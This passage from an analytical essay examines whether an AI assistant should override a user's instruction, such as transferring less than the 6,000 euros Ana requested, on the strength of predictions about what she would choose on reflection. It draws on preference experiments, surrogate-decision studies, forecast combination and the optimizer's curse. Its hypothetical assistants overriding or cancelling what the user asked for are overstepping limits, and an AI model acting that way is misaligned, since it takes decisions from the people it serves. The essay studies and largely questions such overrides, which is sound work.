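The average would be a poor guide to any one person. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, estimates that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An assistant that cut everyone's use by the average of 48 minutes would cut far too much for the first group and far too little for the second. It could do better by asking people whether they want to cut down, because the limits and payments had a larger effect on those who had said they did.

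It is less certain that people would want the planned amount on reflection. Well-being rose by a modest 0.09 standard deviations among those paid to cut down, and the rise among those who could set limits was too small to distinguish from zero. Someone setting a limit during a survey does not necessarily judge better than they do later, just as Joe does not necessarily judge better when he regrets the cake at the mirror.

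Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what people engage with and what they say they want to see. For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the top ten tweets from the feed Twitter selected by predicting engagement, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They rated Twitter's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the other feed, so engagement was a misleading guide mainly for political tweets.

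Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It was about as hostile towards those opponents as Twitter's feed. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately, and not only on impulse. The finding is limited because each user rated only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement. The ratings also measure stated preferences, and users might have rated the tweets differently after reading the other side's best arguments.

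### Revising inconsistent choices

Other experiments come closer to reflection by showing people that some of their choices conflict and letting them change their minds. These experiments measure revised preferences, meaning what people choose after learning that they may have made a mistake.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested 110 people, mostly undergraduates, on six rules from the standard theory of choice. One rule forbids circular rankings like Ana's among the flats. For each rule, subjects could let it choose between lotteries for them or choose themselves. About 85% let the rule choose. Only about 10% did so for control rules that were the opposite of these, so the subjects were not simply accepting whatever the experimenters offered.

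The subjects then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people often break the rules when choosing between them. Subjects who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. When shown a conflict between their choices and a rule they had adopted, subjects could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Of the 468 conflicts, subjects resolved 47% by changing their choices to fit the rule and 13% by dropping the rule, and left 37% unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck regard the original choices in the 47% as mistakes by the subjects' own standards, and suspect that tiredness explains some of the unresolved conflicts.

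Later work makes the 47% look less general. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. Subjects changed their choices to fit a rule more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules. These were the rule against circular rankings and the rule that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice. For some of the others, so few people had adopted the opposite rule that a difference was hard to detect. Bayle and colleagues also cite recent experiments on Allais's puzzle in which people kept their inconsistent choices after reading Savage's argument against those choices.

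Bayle and colleagues then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, testing the rule about removing an option. Participants who had adopted the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory experiment, participants corrected 71% of their violations of the genuine rule. The online experiment used somewhat different lotteries, and its participants were probably less attentive, but the gap is so large that a designer cannot assume a correction rate from one setting will hold in another.

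Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, object that the original experiment made the rules look too attractive. It presented them next to absurd ones and gave subjects no hint of why a sensible person might break them. Herweg and colleagues therefore used lotteries in which such a reason exists. In one pair, a single random draw decides what both lotteries pay:

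| Chance | Lottery 1 pays | Lottery 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying 30 euros, but Lottery 1 has a 42% chance of paying 9 and Lottery 2 only 38%. Lottery 1 is therefore better by the usual rule. But someone who picks it has a 20% chance of getting nothing and knowing that the other lottery would have paid 30. A person who dreads that regret might prefer Lottery 2 even after hearing the rule.

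In the main analysis, 237 subjects faced four rules each and could revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule. About a quarter of the 948 cases were violations with a clear interpretation. In 70% of these, the subject rejected the rule and kept breaking it. In the other 30%, the subject accepted the rule and corrected the choices.

This result does not directly contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck, who counted only violations by people who had first adopted the rule. But both results suggest that how much people change their choices depends on what they are thinking about when they reconsider. A subject who sees only an abstract rule may correct her choice, while one who also sees what she might regret may keep it. To predict what Ana would choose on reflection, an assistant has to know which kind of reflection is meant, and uncertainty about this is procedural uncertainty.

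In the experiment closest to Ana's situation, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, had 596 Cornell students make hypothetical investments for retirement. The students saw the same investments in several formats. For example, a gamble might appear once as two 50% chances in a row and once as a single 25% chance. When a student chose differently in two formats, the researchers showed both choices together and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. The student could then change one choice, both or neither.

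Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and went through the procedure again. Inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4% of possible cases in their first choices to 8.4% by the end, and circular rankings fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Students revised 46% of the pairs that conflicted but only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed, so they were not just changing answers to oblige the experimenters. Their choices continued to depend just as much on whether they could see the other ways their investments might have turned out before that point, so this may be a settled preference.

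Reconsidering made the students more consistent. Benjamin and colleagues found no sign that it made them more or less cautious on average, though their estimates were noisy. If Ana resembled these students, reconsidering would make her figure steadier but wouldn't reliably lower it. The assistant would then have to base its case for a lower sum mainly on what she would learn about restaurants, and the students received no new information of that kind.

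### How well relatives predict patients' choices

Medical researchers have studied for decades how well others can predict what a person would choose, because someone has to decide for patients who cannot. Doctors commonly ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes this as asking what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if she still had the capacity to. This idealizes her only slightly, since it restores her ability to decide without changing her values. Those values often determine the answer because, as *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out, many of these decisions have no medically superior option.

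*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients who could still make their own decisions said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a major stroke. Their relatives or other chosen representatives separately guessed the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 151 situations, the guesses were right about 68% of the time. Representatives the patient had picked did no better than the next of kin the law would have appointed.

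Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help in that review either, although the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, includes a study of 50 pairs in which accuracy was higher when the pair had discussed the patient's preferences. Agreement in the later review's studies ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

A percentage of correct guesses can also make predictors look better than they are. In a study of stroke treatment that is also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug, and their relatives guessed correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so anyone who guessed "yes" every time would have been right 97.5% of the time. Statisticians allow for this with a measure called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and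 0 for agreement no better than chance. Relatives and patients each said yes in 97.5% of cases, so by chance alone they would have agreed about 95.1% of the time. Kappa is the share of the remaining 4.9 points that they achieved:

kappa = (96 − 95.1) / (100 − 95.1) ≈ 0.18

It was even lower in the study's other three scenarios, and slightly below zero in one of them. The relatives knew what most people would want, but they were poor at identifying the patients whose wishes differed.

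Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested general knowledge of this kind on its own. They used surveys of Americans to write a simple rule, which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment only if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The rule took no account of who the patient was, yet it predicted as well as relatives did. In the situations where the two could be compared, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the relatives in 78.4%. These situations were probably easier than average, which would explain why the relatives did better than 68%.

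All these studies test predictions of stated preferences. As Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can determine what patients want once they have lost capacity, so researchers use people's answers about an imagined future. A healthy person's answer about life on a ventilator might change with more experience of it.

### Predictions from a person's own record

Shalowitz and colleagues expected to improve on their rule by adding facts such as age and religion. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea in 2014 into a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would use large surveys to estimate what people similar to the patient want. Critics object that such a model bases a decision about one person on the wishes of others who share her age or background, even though she may have rejected the views common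 in her group.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a version that would learn from the patient herself. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a critique of the proposal, describes it as a large language model further trained on the patient's digital traces, such as social media posts. Ana's assistant has similar data in her messages and bank records. A personalised model could detect ways she differs from other people of her age and income, which a survey-based model would miss.

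Ellis and Huang's agent predicted people's lottery choices from their past ones, so it was predicting their actual preferences rather than what they would prefer on reflection. If Ana tends to agree to loans when friends phone, a model that predicts her actual choices accurately will predict that she'll agree to the next one. That accuracy gives little reason to trust the model's prediction of what she would do after a calm week.

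### Testing a prediction of what someone would want on reflection

None of these experiments tested the assistant's task of predicting a choice that a person has not yet thought through. A researcher could test this by combining their designs. The assistant would record its estimate of 2,000 euros without showing it to Ana, because seeing it might influence her. Ana would then receive the closure rates and have a week to think before naming a sum. The researcher would repeat this with several hundred savers and measure how far their final choices differed from their first instructions and from the assistant's predictions.

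Predictions of how people's choices change on reflection would have to be more accurate than assuming that nobody changes their mind. Among the Cornell students, that assumption would have been right for 98% of the pairs of choices that already agreed and 54% of the pairs that conflicted. A system could therefore have high overall accuracy without ever identifying a person who would change. It should be tested on whether it can predict who will change their choices and how, including which of two conflicting choices a person will keep.

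Even a good result would apply only to the kind of reflection tested. If the assistant predicted well what people choose after learning the closure rates and waiting a week, that would justify some trust in its predictions for that procedure, but it would not show that the assistant could predict what they'd choose after a month with an accountant, or after making all their desires coherent. Researchers could test longer and more demanding procedures one at a time and measure how quickly the errors grow. They would eventually have to stop, because they cannot show Ana the restaurant's future or let her live through each possible outcome before she decides.

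Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer than first choices to what people would choose with full deliberation and no errors. They accept that their experiment probably did not reach those conditions, and that a partial improvement may not bring someone closer to the ideal choice. For example, Ana might lower her figure to 1,000 on learning how many restaurants close, then raise it to 5,000 on learning that her friend's lease is unusually cheap. Someone who checked a prediction of 5,000 when she had learned only the first fact would wrongly conclude that it was far too high. The students' choices did not swing back in this way within a session, which is reassuring about small amounts of reflection but is little evidence about large amounts.

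Two years later, Ana will know whether the restaurant survived, and she can say what she wishes she had invested. But she will have seen only one possible outcome, and losing money may have changed how she feels about risk or about her friend. Her answer also depends on what the assistant did. If it transferred only 2,000, she won't know from experience how losing 6,000 would have felt.

We can therefore check accuracy only for small idealizations. The assistant can still give a figure and a margin of error for a fully informed Ana-Plus, but both come from its own model, and no observation could show that the margin is too narrow.

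## How uncertainty changes the weight of an estimate

According to premise 3, a more uncertain source should get less weight. To test this, suppose that premise 1 is right and that there is a definite sum Ana would choose after learning the closure rates and taking a calm week. Call this sum her reflective choice. Suppose also that the assistant chooses the action with the highest expected value, the average of the action's possible values weighted by probability.

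### Why spread alone makes no difference

Ana has asked an AI assistant to renew her gym membership and her evening language course, and the assistant is considering cancelling one of them instead. It is sure that on reflection she would be mildly glad to lose the membership, a gain of 10 points. For the course, it thinks she is equally likely to be relieved to have her evenings back, a gain of 100, or to miss the course, a loss of 80. The expected value of cancelling the course is half of 100 minus half of 80, which is also 10. The assistant therefore ranks the two cancellations equally, although it is much less sure about the course, and it ranks both above doing as she asked.

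Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for any course of action, however long. The value of a course of action is the amount of each outcome it produces, multiplied by how much the person values that outcome, all added together. The amounts don't depend on what she values. Averaging the total over everything she might value therefore gives the same result as using her average values from the start:

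expected value = sum of (amount of each outcome × average value of that outcome)

When an assistant is uncertain about a person's values, its best action is the one that would be best if the average of the values she might have were known to be her real values. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot planning this way ignores how uncertain it is about what people want. They had their robot plan for the worst case instead, which is a different rule for choosing. Planning with the average also assumes that the assistant will learn nothing more before it acts. If it could learn more, uncertainty can be a reason to ask.

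Something similar holds when the assistant has to decide how much money to transfer. If the amount Ana would want on reflection is equally likely to be 1,000 or 3,000 euros, and the harm of a wrong transfer grows with the square of the error, the best transfer is the mean, 2,000 euros. If the two equally likely amounts are 0 and 4,000 euros, the expected harm is greater, but the best transfer is still 2,000 euros.

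The shape of the distribution can matter. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she would choose zero and a 40% chance that she would choose 5,000. The mean is again 2,000. But if the harm grows in proportion to the error, Ramachandran and Amir's analysis favours the median, which is zero and so further than the mean from the 6,000 she asked for.

### The request as evidence

So far, the 2,000 has been the average of everything the assistant believes about what Ana would choose on reflection. A discount arises earlier, while the assistant is working out that average from several pieces of evidence, including her request.

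Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this idea to the goals that engineers write for robots. In their example, Alice designs a goal for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She doesn't mention lava because she isn't expecting any. In simulated maps with 5% lava, a robot that took her goal literally could drive through the lava. Another robot treated the goal as evidence of what Alice wanted and considered which other goals would have worked equally well on the ground she had in mind. Some of those goals penalised lava, and because the robot planned cautiously, it went around. Ana's 6,000 may likewise have been a sensible instruction for the busy restaurant she was picturing, but it is weaker evidence of what she would want for one that loses money.

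*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends this treatment to many kinds of behaviour, including comparisons, demonstrations and switching a robot off, all of which count as evidence about the same underlying wants.

Ana's request and the assistant's estimate can be treated as two readings of her reflective choice. The request is 6,000, with an error of 2,000, and the estimate is 2,000, with an error of 3,000. "Error" here means the standard deviation, roughly the typical size of a miss. Suppose that both readings are unbiased, so that neither tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. Suppose also that the assistant considered every sum equally likely before seeing either reading (a flat prior).

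The request's error of 2,000 measures how far requests from people like Ana usually are from what they choose on reflection, not how unsure the assistant is about what she typed. An assistant that set this error to zero would always transfer what she asked for, however foolish.

If the assistant gives the request a weight of *w* and the estimate the remaining 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined figure (the square of its error) is:

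variance = *w*² × 2,000² + (1 − *w*)² × 3,000²

This is smallest when *w* is 9/13, or about 0.69. The weights are proportional to one over each variance, so 1/4 for the request and 1/9 for the estimate, which is a ratio of 9 to 4. The combined figure is:

(9 × 6,000 + 4 × 2,000) / 13 ≈ 4,769

The combined estimate of 4,769 has an error of about 1,660, smaller than that of either reading. If the errors follow a bell curve, 4,769 is also the mean of the assistant's updated beliefs, so the assistant should transfer that sum. The argument recommends this kind of discount, which moves the assistant more than two thirds of the way from its estimate to her request.

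The result depends heavily on the size of the estimate's error. If better data reduced the error to 1,000, the estimate's weight would rise to 0.8 and the assistant would transfer 2,800. If the error fell to 100, the discount would almost disappear and the assistant would transfer about 2,010.

Now return to an error of 3,000, but suppose that studies of savers like Ana show that their requests run 3,000 too high on average. The assistant should subtract this bias first, so that the request reads 3,000:

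(9 × 3,000 + 4 × 2,000) / 13 ≈ 2,692

The assistant still gives her request more than twice the weight of the estimate, yet it transfers less than half of what she asked for. So an assistant can give a person's words heavy weight as evidence without doing what she says. The assistant has to get the size of the bias from data. If it knew the bias only to within 1,000, it would have to treat her request as a less accurate reading, with a variance of 5 million instead of 4 million, and would transfer about 2,643.

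In this calculation, the request affects the transfer only as evidence of what Ana would choose on reflection. Suppose the assistant discovers that her friend typed the message on Ana's phone while she was out of the room. The request for 6,000 is then evidence of what the friend wants, and almost none of what Ana would choose on reflection. The assistant's best guess returns to 2,000. That estimate is no more certain than before, but an uncertain estimate loses weight only when there is better evidence to replace it.

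### When the readings share their errors

The two readings are unlikely to be independent. Ana may have named 6,000 after reading her friend's sales forecast, and the assistant may have used the same forecast. If that forecast is too optimistic, both figures will be too high. The assistant may also have reached its figure by adjusting hers.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give the variance of two combined forecasts when their errors are correlated. The correlation, written ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together in fixed proportion. With errors of 2,000 and 3,000, minimising that variance gives:

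weight of the estimate = (4 − 6ρ) / (13 − 12ρ)

| Correlation | Weight of the estimate | Sum to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | €4,769 |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | €5,111 |
| 2/3 | 0 | €6,000 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | €6,941 |

At a correlation of 2/3, the assistant should ignore its estimate completely. This correlation results if the estimate is Ana's request with an unrelated error added. Suppose the assistant subtracted 4,000 from her 6,000 because of a worthless article about restaurants. Its estimate would contain all of the error in her request plus the error from the article, so it would add no information to the request.

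At higher correlations the weight is negative, and the formula gives a larger investment than Ana asked for. Anything that lowers both figures lowers the estimate more, because it is more erratic, so an estimate far below her request suggests that the request is too low. *Too similar to combine?* reports that forecasters usually set negative weights to zero, which is not optimal but has merits because estimates of such weights are very unreliable. An assistant that did this would transfer 6,000.

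The opposite mistake is to count the request twice. Suppose the 2,000 came only from Ana's record and the closure rates, and the assistant has already combined it with her request to reach 4,769. A designer then adds a rule that every estimate must move towards what the user said. If the assistant follows the rule by combining 4,769 and 6,000 as though they were independent estimates, it gets about 5,273, the same result as if Ana had made two separate requests for 6,000. It would calculate that its error had fallen from 1,660 to about 1,280, when the error had actually risen to about 1,725.

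The formula for correlated errors prevents this if the assistant uses the true correlation. The errors in the estimate of 4,769 and in the request have a correlation of about 0.83, and at that value the formula gives the request no further weight. Whether the assistant should discount its estimate therefore depends on how it produced the estimate. If the estimate of 2,000 already takes proper account of everything the assistant knows, including the request, the assistant should not discount it, even if much uncertainty remains.

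Designers could also look for evidence whose errors are less alike. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources together reveal more about what someone wants than either does alone if each rules out possibilities the other leaves open. But most sources from the same setting seem to leave similar possibilities open, so the paper suggests collecting evidence from several settings. For instance, Ana's investments in companies run by strangers might reveal how she feels about risk when a friend isn't influencing her.

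### The best-looking override

An assistant that manages Ana's affairs will consider many overrides and act on those that appear to help her most. This is a further reason to discount its estimates, because the options that look best tend to be those whose benefits it has overestimated.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to select an overestimate, a problem James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose three overrides are all worth nothing to Ana, and the assistant's estimate of each is unbiased with a standard error of 1 point. If the assistant always picks the highest estimate, it will expect an average gain of 0.85 points when the real gain is zero. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation in which the overestimate grows to about twice the standard error with 30 such options.

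The optimizer's curse is weaker when some options really are better than others. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average overestimate at 0.54 standard deviations of the estimation error when the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation apart, and at 0.21 when they are spaced two apart. Their original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in its simulation.

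An overestimate need not lead to a bad choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse is that people expect too much from the option they choose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly says that uncorrected estimates should do well at picking the better of two treatments in an experiment, even though they exaggerate its benefit.

An assistant has more reason to worry about this, because it also has to compare the best override with doing as Ana asked. If it measures gains relative to following her instruction, then following it is worth exactly zero, and no error can inflate that figure. Suppose each of the three overrides would actually make her 0.5 points worse off. The one with the highest estimate would still appear to make her 0.35 points better off on average, so the assistant would often override her and leave her worse off.

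The optimizer's curse can also lead someone to choose a worse option when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, and its label is accurate to within a coin. The other nine boxes each contain 45 coins, but their labels can be wrong by up to 19, and the highest is 60. Someone who picks the box labeled 60 gets 45 coins instead of about 50.

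Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation before choosing. titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post about comparing charities, works through their formula:

weight of the estimate = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

The rest of the weight goes to the prior expectation, which is the typical value of such options. This is inverse-variance weighting again, with that value as the second reading. Suppose the true gains from overriding Ana average zero with a spread of 100 points. An estimate based on one corrected fact has an error of 50, so its weight is 0.8, and an apparent gain of 250 becomes 200. An estimate that assumes a thorough change in her outlook has an error of 200, so its weight is 0.2, and the same gain becomes 50.

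The assistant should clearly prefer the first of these overrides. This doesn't conflict with Ramachandran and Amir's result, which concerns options with the same expected value. The two overrides have the same uncorrected estimate, but their expected values are 200 and 50. After correcting the estimates, the assistant has no reason to correct them again for the remaining spread.

In titotal's simulations, 15 options had estimates with an error of 50 and another 15 had estimates with an error of 200, but the two groups were equally good on average. Choosing by the uncorrected estimates selected one of the noisier options 93% of the time, which was usually a mistake. Choosing by the corrected estimates selected one of the more reliable options 90% of the time, and this method picked the right group in about 75% of cases.

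The weight in this formula depends on the ratio of the two spreads. If decisions about Ana's savings are twice as hard to predict as decisions about her subscriptions, but the true gains from overriding her also vary twice as much, both kinds of estimate should get the same weight. Premise 3 omits this ratio because it bases a source's weight on its uncertainty alone.

The prior expectation also has a large effect. If overriding people usually harms them, so that the average true gain is −50, the less reliable estimate of 250 shrinks to 10 instead of 50. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that it is not obvious which prior to use. For an assistant, choosing a prior means judging how often its users' instructions are mistaken, and a designer who trusts users more will discount the same estimate more heavily.

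The curse probably affects Ana's own request too. She must have considered other uses for the 6,000 euros, and the restaurant appealed to her most, so she is more likely to have overrated it than the uses she rejected. This is one reason requests might be too high, and it supports moving away from the 6,000.

### What the formulas cannot cover

All of these calculations depend on the sizes of the errors, and the 2,000 and 3,000 in Ana's case are made up. Researchers could measure such errors only for small idealizations. Charity evaluators have a similar problem because, as titotal observes, good data on the size of errors tend to exist only where the uncertainty is already small. Partly for such reasons, GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse. But it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because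 most of the evidence for their main benefit comes from a single experiment.

Equal weights can work better than poorly estimated ones. Economists have repeatedly found that a simple average of several forecasts beats a combination with carefully estimated weights, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle. Claeskens and colleagues attribute this to the error added by estimating the optimal weights, which are optimal only if they are known.

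For Ana, a simple average of the independent readings gives 4,000, with an error of about 1,800, compared with about 1,660 for the ideal weights. The ideal weight for the request is 0.69. If the assistant's estimate of that weight is right on average and unrelated to the errors in the readings, using it beats the simple average only if the estimate typically misses by less than 0.19. Estimates that ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 would do about as well as the simple average. When errors are correlated, the assistant would have to estimate the correlation too. Claeskens and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends ignoring correlations when estimating weights, because leaving them out does less damage than estimating them badly. That advice is risky for an assistant that built its estimate from the request, because ignoring the correlation would count the request twice.

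A large disagreement can show that the assumed errors are wrong. With errors of 2,000 and 3,000, a gap of 4,000 between the readings is not surprising. If the assistant had instead assumed errors of 400 and 600, it would still arrive at 4,769, because the ratio is the same, but with a supposed error of only 333. Yet a gap of 4,000 would be more than five times the typical gap between such accurate readings, so either Ana's request or the estimate must be much less reliable than the assistant thought. Her reflective choice is then more likely to be near 6,000 or near 2,000 than near 4,769, which is far from both readings.

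Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study this kind of conflict. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. A system that learns from her words may be confident that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her choices may be equally confident that she prefers cake. At least one of them rests on a bad assumption. Alice may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities together, as the standard rule requires, can then give a meaningless answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend considering a broader range of possibilities instead, including the original two and compromises between them.

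Assuming errors that are too large can also lead to bad decisions. In one simulation, both sources indicated that the user wanted cake. The method closest to inverse-variance weighting assumed such large errors that it left a real chance that she disliked cake, and the simulated cook, which avoided irreversible steps, didn't bake one. With the other methods tested, the cook baked the cake.

Procedural uncertainty doesn't fit the formulas even when the assistant knows the size of every error. Suppose it predicts that Ana would choose 5,000 after learning the closure rates, with an error of 500, and 2,000 if she also had a calm week, with an error of 1,500. Inverse-variance weighting gives these predictions weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which produces an estimate of 4,700. But they are predictions of two different choices, not two estimates of the same quantity. The first gets most of the weight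 only because the effect of learning the closure rates is easier to predict, which is no evidence that Ana should decide without a calm week. The same reasoning would favour whichever procedure changed her least.

If what someone would choose on reflection is indeterminate, there is no correct value to compare the readings with, so an "error of 3,000" has no meaning. The assistant could still enter 6,000 and 2,000 and get 4,769, with no sign of the problem in the arithmetic.

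## Choosing when the true preference is unknown

An assistant that maximizes expected value has no reason to avoid an option merely because it is unsure how much the person would value it. Behavioural economists have developed other rules for a planner, someone who sets policy for others, such as an employer designing a pension plan. The planner sees people choose differently depending on how the options are presented, and does not know which choices to trust. Some of these rules count uncertainty against an option, so they might support premise 3.

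Suppose Ana would invest 6,000 euros in the restaurant if she decided on the evening of her friend's trial dinner, and 2,000 if she decided at home the next morning. She has the same information and options each time. The assistant knows all this, but it doesn't know whether she judges better in the evening or the morning.

### Counting only what no choice contradicts

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank option *x* above option *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the frame. Ana's two choices conflict, so neither investing 6,000 nor investing 2,000 ranks above the other. But if she would always take 8% of the restaurant's profits over 5% for the same money, the assistant can negotiate for 8% without knowing which frame to trust.

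The ranking never runs in a circle, even when the person's choices do. When Ana compared flats in pairs, she chose D over C, E over D and C over E. Suppose she chooses E when she sees all three. Then she never chooses D when E is available, or C when D is available, so E ranks above D and D above C. But she chose C when only C and E were available, and E when all three were, so neither C nor E ranks above the other.

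This criterion also never ranks another available option above one that Ana would choose in at least one frame that counts. The assistant therefore cannot use the criterion to justify overriding her request for 6,000 unless it first argues that her evening choices should not count.

Bernheim and Rangel let a planner exclude choices in this way, for instance when the chooser was confused or manipulated, but they want the reasons stated openly. They doubt that a planner can find those reasons in choices alone when someone chooses one thing in the moment and another in advance, much as Joe sees the cake differently at the counter and at the mirror.

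The planner must also decide what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest considering what would change if someone else made the choice. A red car is still red if a planner chooses it, so its colour is part of the option. Choosing a day early is part of the chooser's situation, so it can be a frame.

*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) describes a case in which a person's feelings about a result depend on who chose it. A man can split a prize equally with a partner or keep it all, and he splits it to avoid feeling guilty. He might be happier if somebody else decided that he should keep everything. Offering him the chance to hand over the decision would not reveal this, because he would feel responsible for handing it over. Similarly, Ana might invest to avoid the guilt of refusing her friend, but be happiest if her bank blocked the transfer, and none of her choices need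 reveal this.

Bernheim uses such cases to argue, as Armstrong and Mindermann do, that choices can reveal a hidden true preference only under assumptions that no one can test using those choices. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes a similar ambiguity in several economic models of imperfect choice. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the problem by treating choices themselves as a guide to welfare. But the resulting ranking is incomplete, so planners get no answer in many of the cases where they most need one.

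### When staying with the default may be a mistake

Many employees keep whatever pension contribution rate their employer sets as the default. They may be sensibly avoiding the effort of choosing, or they may be neglecting a decision that would take an hour. Their choices don't reveal which explanation is right, though much can depend on it.

*Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) describes both possibilities with one model. Employees behave as if leaving the default had a cost, and they leave it only when another rate is better by more than that amount. Goldin and Reck call this an "as-if" cost and use π for the share of it that really harms the employee. This share is 1 if the whole cost is real effort, 0 if employees never consider the decision, and in between if they exaggerate the effort.

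Suppose an employee's preferred rate would be worth $500 more to her than the default, but she acts as if changing it would cost her $2,000. She keeps the default whether π is 0 or 1, but making her choose would leave her $500 better off if π is 0 and $1,500 worse off if π is 1.

Goldin and Reck estimated these costs from the contributions of newly eligible employees at an American firm. The firm added 50 cents to every dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of earnings. About 60% of employees acted as if leaving the default had some cost, and the average cost among them was $3,386 for someone on the median salary of $40,000. The average over all employees was $2,028.

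If the firm could only choose a default between 0% and 15% of earnings, 6% was best for every value of π. This was also the default that the fewest employees would leave. If the firm could instead require everyone to choose a rate, doing so was best when π was below 0.08, which is about $162 of real cost per employee, and the 6% default was best when π was higher.

We cannot infer π from people's choices, but other evidence can suggest a range. At the median employee's wage of $19 an hour, a real cost of $162 would equal more than eight hours of work. Goldin and Reck suspect that most people would find this estimate too high, and a lower real cost favours requiring a choice. But they add that people may dislike pension decisions enough to pay more than their hourly wage to avoid an hour of them.

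Requiring a choice is also the riskier policy. Goldin and Reck compared both policies with an ideal in which everyone gets their preferred rate without cost. For an employee on the median salary, the 6% default falls short of this ideal by about $160 to $200, depending on π, while requiring a choice falls short by between $0 and $1,760. If every value of π from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the expected loss would be 0.4% of earnings with the default and 2.3% with a required choice.

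All these figures assume that employees who choose a rate choose well. If they would save more than about 7% too little, requiring a choice is never the best policy, even if choosing takes no effort. Whether Americans save too little is disputed, so the firm also has to judge whether its employees would, which it can't determine from their choices.

*Rationalizations and mistakes* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) extends the analysis to people who stay in the same health plan or fail to claim benefits. An assistant faces the same difficulty whenever its user hasn't changed a setting. If Ana has kept the same savings account for ten years, she may be content with it or may never have thought about it.

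### Weighing the frames

Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, try to complete Bernheim and Rangel's ranking. They make three assumptions that Bernheim and Rangel do not:

1. The person has a true preference, which determines what she should choose.
2. Within any one frame, her choices are consistent.
3. In at least one of the frames, her choices reveal her true preference.

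The planner doesn't know which frame that is. But if Ana would choose the 8% share over the 5% share in every frame, her true preference must favour the 8% share too. The three assumptions therefore justify Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, and also make it meaningful to ask how likely each frame is to be the right one.

When the frames disagree, a planner who follows the standard axioms of expected utility theory will add up the option's values in the different frames, giving each frame a weight:

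value of an option = sum of (weight of the frame × value of the option in that frame)

Economists use the same formula to add up the welfare of different people. Here, the evening Ana and the morning Ana take the place of two people. Naik and Reck say each weight can be the probability that a frame reveals the true preference, or a judgement about how much that perspective should count. If Thoma is right that Ana may have no precise true preference, the weights can only be judgements, and they then express the planner's own values.

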